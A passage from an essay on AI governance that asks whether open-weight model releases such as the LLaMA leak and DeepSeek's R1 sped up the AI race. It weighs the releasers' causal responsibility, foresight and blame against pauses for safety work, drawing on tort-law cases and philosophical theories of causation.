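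A smaller finding in the same study is more useful on the question of racing. Björkegren looked at the median date that Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave for the first general AI system, and found that it shifted similarly around open and closed releases. If publishing the weights had made forecasters expect AGI sooner than a closed model would have, the date should have moved more after open releases. This is only mild evidence against an effect, because the open models were usually weaker and their openness could have made up for the difference in capability.

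### How fast the frontier is moving

The frontier was clearly advancing faster by November 2026. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Public models had gone from tasks of about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

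A steady lag in months therefore means a growing difference in ability. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little less than half as long. If it doubled every 7.2 months, the same model could handle tasks about two-thirds as long. Open developers may have stayed within a few months of the frontier since 2023 while their models fell further behind in ability.

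OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, an earlier stage in a model's development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The text in this case was OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

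The timing gives little support to the claim that open releases caused the acceleration. The LLaMA leak, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and R1 all came during the slower period, and the faster one began about a year after R1. An effect could have taken a year to appear, but it would then be hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes that year. Developers had more computing power and money, and they were using AI for a growing share of their own research, which would speed up progress even without open weights.

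The loss data can't rule out an effect either, because they come from one company and don't cover the training explained in DeepSeek's R1 paper, which turns a base model into a reasoning model. If R1 sped up other developers' work on reasoning, that would show up in scores on tasks such as METR's. But OpenAI had already shown with o1 and o3 that reasoning models worked, so every developer had reason to invest in them before R1 came out.

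### Enough of a lead to pause?

Bostrom argued that a developer with close rivals loses the option to pause for safety work. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* under which American developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

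The table shows several estimates of the lag minus these delays, counting a month as 30.4 days and assuming that the trailing developers keep progressing at the same speed.

| Estimate of the lag | Lag | Left after six weeks | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model in December 2026 | 93 days | 51 days | 3 days |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | 122 days | 80 days | 32 days |
| Epoch AI, stricter rule | 183 days | 141 days | 93 days |
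| Epoch AI, China behind the US, average to late 2025 | 213 days | 171 days | 123 days |
| Private benchmarks, about nine months | 274 days | 232 days | 184 days |

Frontier developers could pause for either period without open-weight models overtaking them, though by Raschka's count a 90-day pause would leave almost no lead. Bostrom's example, a safety method that takes six months to build, would use up the whole lead on the first two estimates and almost exactly all of it on the third. Repeated pauses are harder to sustain, because a developer that waits 90 days before each new generation while its rivals never wait has to make up the lost time between pauses.

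Open models weren't the main constraint on Anthropic's decision, because OpenAI and Google were closer rivals. Anthropic delayed its training anyway, which shows that a company with close rivals can choose to wait for six weeks. If a law required every American developer to pause, their positions relative to one another would stay about the same, but they would risk their lead over Chinese developers, most of whom publish their weights. How far open models lag would then matter a great deal to how long a pause Congress would accept.

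Subtracting the length of a pause from the American lead may overstate how much the lead would shrink. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, as the US government alleges, they would also slow down while American companies released nothing new, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause. But American companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause in training, and Chinese developers could go on learning from those for a while.

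### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful missing evidence is inside the companies. Comparing OpenAI's release plans from early January and February 2025, including the number of days set aside for safety tests, would show whether R1 changed anything. Courts and regulators can demand such documents, but outside researchers can't. Researchers would also need records of why the company made a change to attribute it to open weights in particular.

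If developers had to record which weights, published methods and synthetic data went into each model, researchers could see how many models near the frontier depended on an open release. They could then compare how quickly each developer advanced before and after a release it had used, allowing for changes in its computing power and staff. At present, outsiders can often identify a borrowed architecture but can seldom tell how much time it saved.

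Researchers could also apply Björkegren's approach to release schedules instead of bonds, testing whether rivals release their next models sooner after an open release than after a closed one of equal quality. The closed releases would serve as a baseline for the effect of competition alone. But there are few releases to compare. If the time to a rival's next model typically varies by 40 days for unrelated reasons, then with 23 open and 24 closed releases, the margin of error on the difference would be about 23 days either way. The study would probably miss an effect of a week or two, which could still matter to a company that has cut its safety testing to a few days.

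Even a much larger sample would be biased, because developers choose whether and when to release their weights. Developers that are behind do so more often than leaders, and they may do so when competition is already intensifying. A leak is the best natural experiment in this respect, because the developer doesn't choose its date. But LLaMA leaked only eleven days before OpenAI launched GPT-4, so any effect of the leak on rivals' schedules would be very hard to separate from the effect of GPT-4.

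## Causal responsibility when others would have acted anyway

Even if better evidence showed that open releases left AI developers less time for safety work, the releasers could still deny premise 3 of the argument for blame, that they contributed causally to the harm, in two ways. They could say that someone else would soon have published a similar model, so their own release made no lasting difference. Or they could say that rival companies chose to speed up, so the rivals caused the harm.

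Judges have long heard similar replies in cases about fires, floods and stabbings. Their decisions show where some natural ideas about causation go wrong, though they don't settle whether a court would hold Meta or DeepSeek liable.

### The but-for test

Courts in the English-speaking world usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. If it would not, the act was a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* says the test is attractive because people care whether an act made a difference.

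Whoever leaked LLaMA's weights on 3 March 2023 caused the public to have them the next day, because the public would not otherwise have had them by then. The market fall of January 2025 probably would not have happened if DeepSeek had not built R1. But publishing R1's weights probably did not cause the fall, because investors would probably have reacted the same way to a closed model.

Whether an act caused harm depends on which alternative one compares it with. If DeepSeek had not published R1's weights when it did, it might have sold access to a closed R1, published only the paper, or waited until spring. A critic of open weights should compare the real R1 with a closed one, because the criticism is of publishing the weights. Lawyers similarly ask whether the wrongful aspect of an act caused the harm. In one old case, a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree fell there. The train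 would have escaped at either a lower or a higher speed, so it is hard to say that the speeding itself caused the accident.

It is also difficult to prove what would have happened otherwise. If someone destroys a boat's life preserver and a sailor later drowns, nobody can be sure that the crew would have thrown it in time, or far enough. Claims about what OpenAI would have done without R1 are at least as speculative.

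### Overdetermination

The but-for test fails when several causes are each enough for the outcome. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the house would still have burned without the first fire or without the second. The test therefore implies that neither fire was a cause, a result judges have found absurd.

The fires may also arrive one after the other. If the first destroys the house before the second arrives, the first is clearly the cause, even though the house would have burned anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption. People who say that someone else would have released a similar model are usually describing pre-emption, because the substitutes they mention came out later.

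In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk that two people could lift. All three lift it. No walker's effort was necessary, and none was enough alone, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody helped to rescue the jogger.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated a better test in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and the legal scholar Richard Wright later developed it. Under this test, usually called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome. The first and second walkers' efforts were together enough to lift the trunk, but the second walker's effort alone was not. The first walker therefore helped to cause the rescue, and the same reasoning applies to the other two.

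The test also works when the fires arrive one after the other. The first fire, a standing house and dry weather formed a set of conditions sufficient for the destruction. The second fire was not part of any such set, because the house had already burned down when it arrived.

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that the but-for test focuses on an imaginary world when the question is how something happened in the real one. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, keeps the comparison between the two, combining the NESS test with a requirement that a cause make a difference.

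### LLaMA and its possible substitutes

Under the NESS test, the leaker helped cause the burst of tinkering in March 2023. The published weights, llama.cpp and many willing hobbyists were together sufficient to produce it, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the weights. Meta's decision to send out complete copies is part of the same explanation, because the leaker needed one to upload.

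The test doesn't make the leak a cause of everything that happened afterwards. To show that the leak left OpenAI or Google less time for safety work, a critic would have to trace an actual sequence of events from the weights to a change of schedule. No such sequence has come to light. The lack of a known connection is a better defence for the leaker and Meta than the existence of substitutes.

Still, other developers released substitutes. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released the 40-billion-parameter Falcon in late May 2023, about twelve weeks after the LLaMA leak. Alibaba published the first Qwen model in August, and Mistral published its first model in late September. People without a large training budget could build on any of these models.

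Not all of the alternatives to LLaMA were independent of it. Mistral's founders included two researchers who had worked on LLaMA, and Alibaba's engineers adapted LLaMA's published design. Both facts weaken the claim that the same models would have appeared if Meta had never built LLaMA. Neither depends on the leak, since Meta had employed the researchers and published the design before the weights leaked. Falcon is the best candidate for an independent substitute, but the largest Falcon model available in May 2023 was harder to run at home than the small LLaMA models that hobbyists had put on laptops and phones.

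### R1 and its possible substitutes

Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day as R1, so anyone looking for proof that a Chinese laboratory could match o1 had two examples, either of which would have been enough. But Kimi's weights were private, so it could not have replaced R1 as a model to download.

Alibaba is a more likely source of an open substitute. It published the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024, almost eight weeks before R1. That model scored 50% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. Alibaba released a much stronger version on 6 March 2025, 45 days after R1. If Alibaba would have released that version on the same day without R1, DeepSeek made a strong open reasoning model available about six weeks sooner.

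That condition is uncertain. Alibaba's team had several weeks to study R1 and mentioned it when announcing their own model, so R1 may have led Alibaba to release its substitute sooner. Later open models are not a defense of DeepSeek either if the companies that released them might have kept them closed without its example.

### When a substitute excuses

If someone else would have caused the same harm, a person may owe less for it even if they still caused it. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, treats what someone caused and what they owe as separate questions. He defends a "no-worse-off" limit in tort law, which makes people compensate those they wrongfully harm. Under this limit, the defendant does not have to pay if the same harm would almost certainly, not just probably, have happened without anyone acting wrongfully.

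The words "by anyone" matter when there is more than one wrongdoer. Suppose a careless railway company's sparks start the first fire. If lightning started the second, the owner would have lost the house even if everyone had behaved well, so the company owes nothing. If a second careless company started it, neither company can avoid liability by arguing that the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway.

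This creates a problem for the defence that someone else would have released a similar model. If publishing strong weights is wrong because it intensifies a dangerous race, then Falcon's release was wrong too, and Meta can't excuse itself by citing it. If Falcon's release was innocent, the critic has to explain why Meta's deliberate releases were not. Either way, the comparison with Falcon shows little about Meta's causal responsibility and mainly raises the question of whether publishing weights is wrong at all.

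The leak is a partial exception, because the alleged wrong was Meta's carelessness or the leaker's unauthorised distribution. A critic can consistently object to both and accept Falcon's planned release. Falcon might then count as an innocent substitute, though only from the day it came out. But the likelihood that another approved applicant would have uploaded LLaMA does not reduce the leaker's blame, since that would have been the same wrong. It also counts against Meta, because the more likely a leak was, the riskier it was to distribute the files.

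A substitute must also produce the same loss. In Wright's example, a flood from a negligently built dam destroys a house that a lightning fire was about to burn. If the owner has fire insurance but no flood insurance, the flood leaves them worse off than the fire would have. Similarly, a model released six months later may reach developers who have better tests and safeguards by then. Its release would not do the same harm, even if the models were equally capable.

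Lawyers disagree about the limit itself. A recent draft of the American Law Institute's summary of the law on remedies rejected it, and Wright criticises that decision in *Causation, Contribution and the No Worse Off Limitation on Liability*.

### Bringing a harm forward

Two English cases show when a later event limits how long a wrongdoer is liable. In *Jobling v. Associated Dairies* (1981), an employer negligently disabled a worker, who later developed an unrelated illness that would have disabled him anyway. The House of Lords made the employer pay only for the period before the illness would have disabled him. In *Baker v. Willoughby* (1969), a negligent driver injured a man's leg, and a thief later shot the same leg, which surgeons had to amputate. The driver remained liable for the lasting disability because the later injury was also wrongfully caused.

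The reasoning in *Jobling* suggests a sensible way to treat open releases. If a release brought a harmful change forward by four months, and an innocent event would then have produced the same change anyway, the releaser is responsible for the harm during those four months but not for the harm after them.

The relevant period for the leak was at most 137 days, ending when Meta released Llama 2. If Falcon was an adequate substitute and releasing it wasn't wrongful, the period shrinks to about twelve weeks. Meta can't use Llama 2 to limit its own responsibility if releasing Llama 2 was also wrongful, because Wright's comparison leaves out everyone's wrongs, including the defendant's. Critics who object to every open release therefore can't use the July date, though those who object only to the leak can.

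These figures measure how much sooner people could download a model, not how much sooner the frontier advanced. The frontier might have advanced the full 137 days sooner if the leading developers were waiting for something that hobbyists discovered, but otherwise it might not have advanced any sooner. The available evidence is closer to the second possibility.

The harm from losing a month also depends on what people would have done with it. Suppose safety researchers work at a steady rate and would have had 60 months before some dangerous system arrived. If a release brings it four months sooner, they have 56 months, about 7% less. The lost time might make no difference, or they might have needed it to finish one critical test. If the same release gave them better models to study, they might get more done in 56 months than they would have in 60.

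Wright and Puppe object to treating the timing of a harm as part of what a cause must explain. They argue that anyone can turn an irrelevant fact into a "cause" by adding it to the description, for instance by asking what caused the death of a man wearing a hat. They also point out that a cause can delay a harm. One enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, and another, unaware of this, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst, perhaps later than the poison would have killed him, but emptying the canteen still caused his death.

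This is a good objection to using dates to decide whether something was a cause at all. It has less force against the charge that the releases compressed timelines, because the lost time is itself the alleged harm and doesn't have to be added to the description to make the argument work.

### Intervening voluntary acts

The other causal defence is that rivals made their own decisions. OpenAI's managers decide how long OpenAI tests a model, and DeepSeek can't shorten those tests by publishing model weights.

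Hart and Honoré gave this idea its best-known form. Any event has many necessary conditions, such as oxygen for a fire, so they looked for a way to distinguish causes from background conditions. On their account, a free, informed, voluntary human act or an abnormal coincidence breaks the causal chain if it comes between an earlier act and the harm. The earlier act then becomes part of the background. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers uses psychological experiments to argue that ordinary people reason in roughly this way.

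Suppose someone lights the fuse of a bomb to blow up a prison wall and leaves, and the fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it for fun, and the explosion kills a guard. On the usual legal view, the stranger's act breaks the chain of causation between the first person's act and the death, even though the first person expected the bomb to kill the guard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several conditions a later act must meet to have this effect. The table applies them to the leaker, who acted after Meta had distributed copies, and to an imaginary laboratory that cuts its safety tests after R1.

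| Condition | The leaker, after Meta | A laboratory, after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acted later, and contributed significantly | Yes | Yes |
| Had a motive that the earlier party did not supply | Apparently | Doubtful, since R1 gave it a reason to hurry |
| Was highly culpable, usually by intending the harm or being reckless | Intended the distribution, but perhaps not the harm | Only if it knew that shorter tests were dangerous |
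| Acted without threats or necessity | Yes | Yes, unless its survival was at stake |
| Was a responsible agent | Presumably | Yes |

By these conditions, the leaker's act more plausibly broke the causal chain than the laboratory's decision to hurry did. Meta gave the leaker access to the files but no evident reason to upload them, whereas a competitor's release gives a laboratory a reason to hurry.

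One could read the condition about motives more narrowly. Hart and Honoré thought that people who urge someone to commit a crime cause that person to act only if they use "threats, lies or authority" (quoted in Glanville Williams, *Finis for Novus Actus*). DeepSeek used none of these on OpenAI. The narrow reading has an advantage, because without it anyone who competes successfully might count as causing whatever their rivals do in response.

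### Why a predictable response may not break the chain

A person who makes a wrongful act possible can still be responsible for the harm, even if someone else freely chose to commit it. In *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole the owner's jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable, because the decorator was supposed to guard against that kind of theft.

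Meta resembles the decorator in this respect. It had adopted an approval process to control who got the weights, and that process should have prevented a recipient from leaking them. Meta therefore still contributed to the model's spread, even though the leaker chose freely and may deserve more blame for it.

*Causation and Legal Responsibility* (Wright, 2025) gives a general version of this reasoning. A later event relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility only if the event was highly unexpected and the harm would not have happened without it. Wright separates attempts to reduce a danger, such as a clumsy rescue, from attempts to exploit it. Under the American rule he cites, a third party's deliberate wrong relieves the first party unless they realised, or should have realised, that it was likely. The decorator is therefore responsible for a predictable theft but may not be for an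 astonishing one. Wright defends keeping this limit on responsibility, arguing that it would be unjust to make people answer for harm that occurred only because of something extraordinary.

It is ordinary for a company to speed up after a competitor's success, so OpenAI's freedom to choose doesn't by itself rule out DeepSeek as a cause. Premise 4 covers the separate question of what DeepSeek could foresee about its rivals' safety work.

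Outside the law, the idea that a free choice always breaks the causal chain has unattractive results. A publican might keep serving whisky to a customer who has said he is about to drive home. The customer drives freely and is to blame if he hits someone. But the publican helped to bring it about and is also responsible, because one person's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's.

### The shorter test and the lower wage

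Suppose a company plans to test a new model for 60 days. On day 10, a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model, and the company launches on day 20. Its model has a serious flaw that testers would have found on day 40, and the flaw harms some users. The company caused the harm by launching early. The rival's release also contributed if the company would otherwise have finished the tests.

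If the testers would have missed the flaw even after 60 days, neither the shorter test nor the release made a difference to these users. A critic therefore needs to show both that the company lost testing days and that those days would have been useful.

The company might also have made the same decision even if its rival had kept the weights private. Anyone who blames DeepSeek for OpenAI's hurry on this basis should be equally willing to blame Google or Anthropic for launching a good closed model.

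Suppose there are two bakeries on the same street. One finds a cheaper supplier and lowers its prices. The other predictably loses customers and cuts its workers' wages. The first bakery's decision is a but-for cause of the wage cut, but few people would blame it. It lowered its prices by fair means, its customers benefited, and the second bakery could have accepted a smaller profit.

The first bakery in this example contributed to the wage cut but did nothing wrong, so a critic who shows that someone contributed to a harm has not yet shown that they are to blame. If DeepSeek contributed to shorter tests simply by offering a good, cheap product, it may have done nothing wrong either.

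If the bakery knows that its rival can match the lower price only by selling unsafe bread, it has a reason to hesitate that it didn't have when only wages were at stake. Even so, most people would expect food inspectors to deal with the unsafe bread and would not ask the first bakery to keep its prices high. AI developers have had much less outside inspection, so they have less reason to assume that someone else will stop a reckless rival. Their competition also endangers people who are neither their customers nor their employees. These differences make the releaser's contribution more serious than the bakery's, but they don't make ordinary competition wrong.

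### Dividing the causal contribution

Braham and van Hees measure how much each party contributed by counting the sets of conditions in which its action was necessary. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI would shorten its tests if Google alone came close to it, or if any two of Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek did. Suppose also that all four come close, so it does.

If any one rival had not acted, the outcome would still have happened. Applying the measure means counting the groups of rivals that would have been enough to produce the outcome with a given rival but not without it.

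- Google is necessary in four groups: alone, or with any one of the other three.
- DeepSeek is necessary in two groups, one with Anthropic and one with Meta. The same is true of each of the other two smaller rivals.
- The total is 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10, so Google's share is 40% and DeepSeek's is 20%.

If one counted only groups in which every member was needed, Google would appear once and each of the others twice. Google's share would then be 14% and DeepSeek's 29%, even though Google alone could produce an effect that required two of the others. Braham and van Hees reject this narrower count for that reason, using a similar example about a committee vote.

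They also count separate actions by the same party. If three firms each pour a different poison into a river, and each poison alone would kill the fish, each firm makes a third of the causal contribution. If one firm takes over another's business and pours in both poisons, its share rises to two-thirds. By the same logic, a company that releases several models may contribute more than someone who uploads one, provided each release helped produce the outcome.

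Nobody can calculate real shares of causal responsibility for the AI race, because nobody knows which combinations of rivals would have been enough. The 20% in the example would also be DeepSeek's share for being a competitor, whether its models were open or closed. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) examine the more basic question of whether causal contribution comes in degrees at all.

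A person's share of the blame can differ from their causal share. Braham and van Hees imagine a junior officer who orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer stands by in silence. The soldiers would have obeyed the senior officer, so the order and the silence contribute equally to the execution. But the senior officer had the authority to stop it and is therefore more responsible.

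They also consider a voter who supports a harmful proposal that would have passed without that vote. The voter made no causal contribution, but only by luck, since the vote would have counted if others had voted differently. If this is right, a developer that carelessly publishes dangerous weights may be to blame for taking the risk even if nobody ends up using them, although it can't be to blame for a harm that it didn't help to cause.

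### Many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they had contributed and what they could have known and done, rather than assigning all responsibility to the person at the top or to the organisation as a whole.

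The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later defined the problem more narrowly, as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any individual member. A member might not be responsible because they did not help cause the outcome, did nothing wrong, could not have known, or had no real choice.

With open releases, each party could deny responsibility for the race. The leaker could say that another recipient would have leaked the files, and Meta could say that the leaker did it. DeepSeek could say that OpenAI set its own schedule, while OpenAI could say that competitors forced it to act. OpenAI's investors could say that they only supplied money, and each government could say that other countries would have raced on without it. If all these replies succeeded, nobody would be responsible for a race that they had all helped to create.

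But most of the replies fail as denials of causation. A fire that burns down a house is a cause of the damage even if a second fire would have burned it down anyway, and an act can still be a cause when its effect depends on someone else's predictable decision. If no individual is to blame, it will probably be because each had an excuse or a good enough reason for contributing.

Small contributions can also add up. If ten releases each brought the same development forward by a further two weeks, it would arrive about 20 weeks early, even though each releaser could truthfully say that two weeks was not much. The effects add up only if they don't overlap. If several releases would each have caused the same two-week advance, the total is still two weeks.

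### Complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people can be accountable for what they do together even if no individual makes a difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the destruction would have been much the same without any one crew. In Kutz's view, each crew member is accountable because they intentionally took part in the joint project.

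This fits the spread of LLaMA well. People who shared the torrent each passed on pieces of the same files, and most of them could have stopped without any effect, but they still knowingly took part in distributing the model. The same reasoning could cover employees who knowingly help their company rush a release.

Kutz's main argument doesn't fit the relationship between DeepSeek and OpenAI. The companies had no joint project of cutting safety tests or of racing. Each wanted to do well and would have been happy to see the other slow down. The argument therefore can't show that a releaser is accountable for a competitor's decision just because both companies were in the same race.

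Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin use a more causal idea of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), which grew partly out of the dilemmas of humanitarian aid workers. In their account, someone is complicit when they knowingly contribute to another person's wrongdoing. How bad this is depends on how serious the wrong is, how much they contribute, how freely and knowingly they act, and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

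By this standard, DeepSeek's complicity in any shortening of OpenAI's tests would be slight. Its contribution was indirect, it did not share OpenAI's purpose, and it may not have known what OpenAI would do. It would also be complicit only if shortening the tests was wrong, which isn't always the case. Someone who invested in a laboratory and urged it to launch before finishing its tests would be much more complicit.

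### Comparing the parties

The table compares the parties' contributions to a closer race with less time for safety work.

| Party | Contribution | Control | What it could have done instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaker | Made LLaMA public months early, with no known effect on the frontier | Full control of the upload, none of what followed | Kept the files private, at no cost |
| Meta | Distributed LLaMA widely, then published a series of stronger models | Full control of its releases, little of approved users | Run LLaMA for researchers on its own servers, or kept later models closed |
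| DeepSeek | Surprised its rivals, and published weights and methods that others used | Full control of publication, none of rivals' schedules | Launched R1 with private weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi k1.5 |
| Closed laboratories | Advanced the frontier and set their own testing times | Direct control of both | Tested for longer, and accepted a later launch |
| Investors | Paid for much of the computing power and staff | Strong for the largest, weak for most | Made their money conditional on safety work |
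| Governments | Left much safety testing to the companies | Power over companies at home, little abroad | Required tests, or sought agreements with other countries |

The leaker could have acted differently more easily than anyone else involved, since not uploading the files would have taken no effort or money. That makes the leak harder to excuse, but its effect on the AI race seems to have been small.

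Meta contributed more to the race than whoever leaked LLaMA, because it kept releasing models for years, each better than the last. It could have stopped at any point, and it did keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026. DeepSeek probably did more than Meta to change how other companies behaved, especially in China, but the alarm over R1's quality and price isn't a reason to blame DeepSeek for releasing the weights.

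The closed laboratories had the most direct control over the harm that premise 2 describes. A laboratory that shortens its safety tests makes that decision itself, whatever its rivals do. Competition limited the laboratories' options, but they still had some, since OpenAI postponed gpt-oss and Anthropic delayed a training run. If there was a harmful loss of testing time, the company that cut the tests is therefore more responsible for it than a company that gave it a reason to hurry.

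A small shareholder could have done almost nothing about any of this, but a company that supplies billions of dollars in computing power could have insisted on a minimum testing period. The company might reply that another investor would have offered the money without conditions. The releasers use the same defence, and it has the same weakness, because investing recklessly isn't excused by the fact that someone else would have done it.

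Governments mostly contributed by not acting. Lawyers usually hold people responsible for failing to prevent a harm only if they had a duty to do so. Governments have some duty to protect the public, so their inaction can count as a cause, but that doesn't make the companies less responsible. *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (2025) discusses the view that an omission can be a cause but can't relieve anyone else of causal responsibility. If a bystander with a duty to help leaves a stabbing victim to bleed, the attacker has still killed the victim. Likewise, a company that rushed a dangerous model to market could not defend itself by saying that no law had stopped it.

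More than one government may have failed to act. Suppose the race would have continued unless both the United States and China had restrained their companies, and neither did. Each can say that acting alone would have achieved nothing. Courts often accept this argument when two omissions were each enough for the harm. It is less convincing for governments, which can negotiate with each other and can be at fault for not trying.

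Besides failing to act, the United States removed a requirement that companies share safety test results when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares removing a protection to stopping a lifeguard from reaching a drowning swimmer. Courts often, but not always, treat stopping the lifeguard as causing the death. Withdrawing one's own help looks more like an omission than blocking someone else's help does. The revocation also could have caused harm only if the requirement would have prevented some. The requirement obliged companies to report their tests but did not set how long the tests had to last, so it may not have given safety teams more time.

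## Foresight, intention and justification

A releaser that helped cause a closer race and some loss of safety may still not be to blame. It may have been unable to foresee the harm, which would defeat premise 4 of the argument for blame, or it may have had a good enough reason to publish anyway, which would defeat premise 5.

Two court cases about one fire show how these replies fit together. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, carelessly spilled oil into the water. Sparks from welding later set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owner lost its case in 1961 because the judges found that the crew could have foreseen oil fouling the wharf but not a fire. The owners of the two ships presented different evidence and won their case in 1966. The judges concluded that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire.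 They reasoned that a reasonable person ignores even a small risk only for a good reason, and there was no good reason to spill oil.

The first case implies that a company could know its model might help fraudsters without foreseeing that rivals would cut their safety tests. The second implies that even a faint warning about racing could make a release wrong if the company had no good reason for it. Meta and DeepSeek could offer many reasons for their releases, so a critic needs either stronger evidence of foresight or an answer to those reasons.

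### What the releasers could have known

Warnings about misuse were public well before LLaMA. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the others in May, August and November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described the reaction of academics in the field to the decision to withhold the larger versions as largely negative.

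Meta could therefore say in 2023 that publishing models was normal in its profession. Custom is some evidence of what is reasonable, but a whole profession can be careless. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugs liable because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though carrying them was not yet the general custom.

A leak was also foreseeable. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI at first offered only on hosted servers and whose weights leaked 12 days later. The paper appeared in the same month that Meta announced LLaMA, but the Stable Diffusion leak had happened the year before. Meta had also received the senators' letter about fraud and malware six weeks before it released Llama 2.

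The evidence about racing was thinner. Bostrom had warned in 2016 that openness could make the last stage of a race closer. He also worried about speed, because safety researchers tend to share their work anyway, so more openness would speed up the rest of AI research more than theirs. But the same paper could also have encouraged a Meta manager, since Bostrom thought that a single developer's decision to be somewhat more open about its basic research would probably have good effects in the short and medium term. His worry was also about the approach to superintelligence, and Llama 2 was roughly level with GPT-3.5.

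Later expert assessments made the danger of racing look smaller. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, mainly because of misuse. They accepted that outsiders' ideas might feed back into frontier research, but expected frontier advances to come almost entirely from leading laboratories, because few others had the money, chips, data and staff. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar view in its July 2024 report on open weights. In the chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, it judged that open weights were unlikely to affect the market for advanced models substantially.

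NTIA published its report a week after Llama 3.1 came out, so Meta can't have relied on it for that release. But the report shows that an informed agency with no commercial stake could look at the same facts and expect little effect at the frontier. Zuckerberg's prediction that publishing one model would not give away a lasting advantage was convenient for Meta, but it was not careless. The prediction also shows that he had thought about what rivals would gain, though he seems to have treated their gain as a possible loss for Meta and not as a danger to anyone else.

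DeepSeek also had warning that its releases could provoke competitors. In May 2024 it released DeepSeek-V2 at about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut the price of a basic model five days later, ByteDance matched DeepSeek's price with its best model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. In an interview that July, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had "accidentally" become a catfish, meaning a company that stirs up a market, and that the reaction had been very surprising.

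After that, Liang had good reason to expect rivals to respond to a cheap, strong model like R1. But the response he had seen was a round of price cuts, which helped customers, and DeepSeek had provoked it with its own prices rather than by publishing weights. Those cuts gave him no particular reason to think that an American company would spend less time on safety tests. Like the crew in the first Sydney case, he could foresee one effect of his action but not the one that later mattered.

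Anyone who published strong weights after R1 has less of an excuse, because the likely reactions were better known. By the time Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, companies and governments had already shown how they respond to such a release, and OpenAI had publicly said that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model.

### Beating rivals, speeding up the field, or accepting more speed

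A releaser may want to beat its rivals, want the whole field to advance faster, or want neither and accept faster progress as a side effect. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the releaser would have considered its plan a failure if the effect had not happened.

If OpenAI had ignored R1 and kept to its schedule, DeepSeek would have lost nothing it was aiming for. Asked in 2024 about ByteDance's price cut, Liang said that DeepSeek didn't really care. He did want Chinese companies to stop following American ones, which is a wish to compete, but his rivals could have spent as long as they liked on testing without preventing that.

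Meta intended its Llama releases to bring about at least some faster development by others. Zuckerberg's plan relied on outsiders improving the software and hardware around Meta's models, and it would have failed if nobody had built anything on Llama. Touvron and colleagues had openly hoped for faster development when they released LLaMA, and Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek wanted to "drive the development of the entire ecosystem".

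Remarks from 2026 suggest that Liang wants to move fast himself, though their origin is uncertain. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, call comments about US-Chinese competition that spread online that July "widely attributed" to him. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* is a selection of questions and answers from a recording he has not confirmed. In it he says that DeepSeek builds each model mainly to help its own staff build the next one, and calls this the fastest route to AGI. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang did not sound like someone racing against time, but the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours. Investors may simply not have asked about them. The meeting took place more than a year after R1, so it is weak evidence of what he intended in January 2025.

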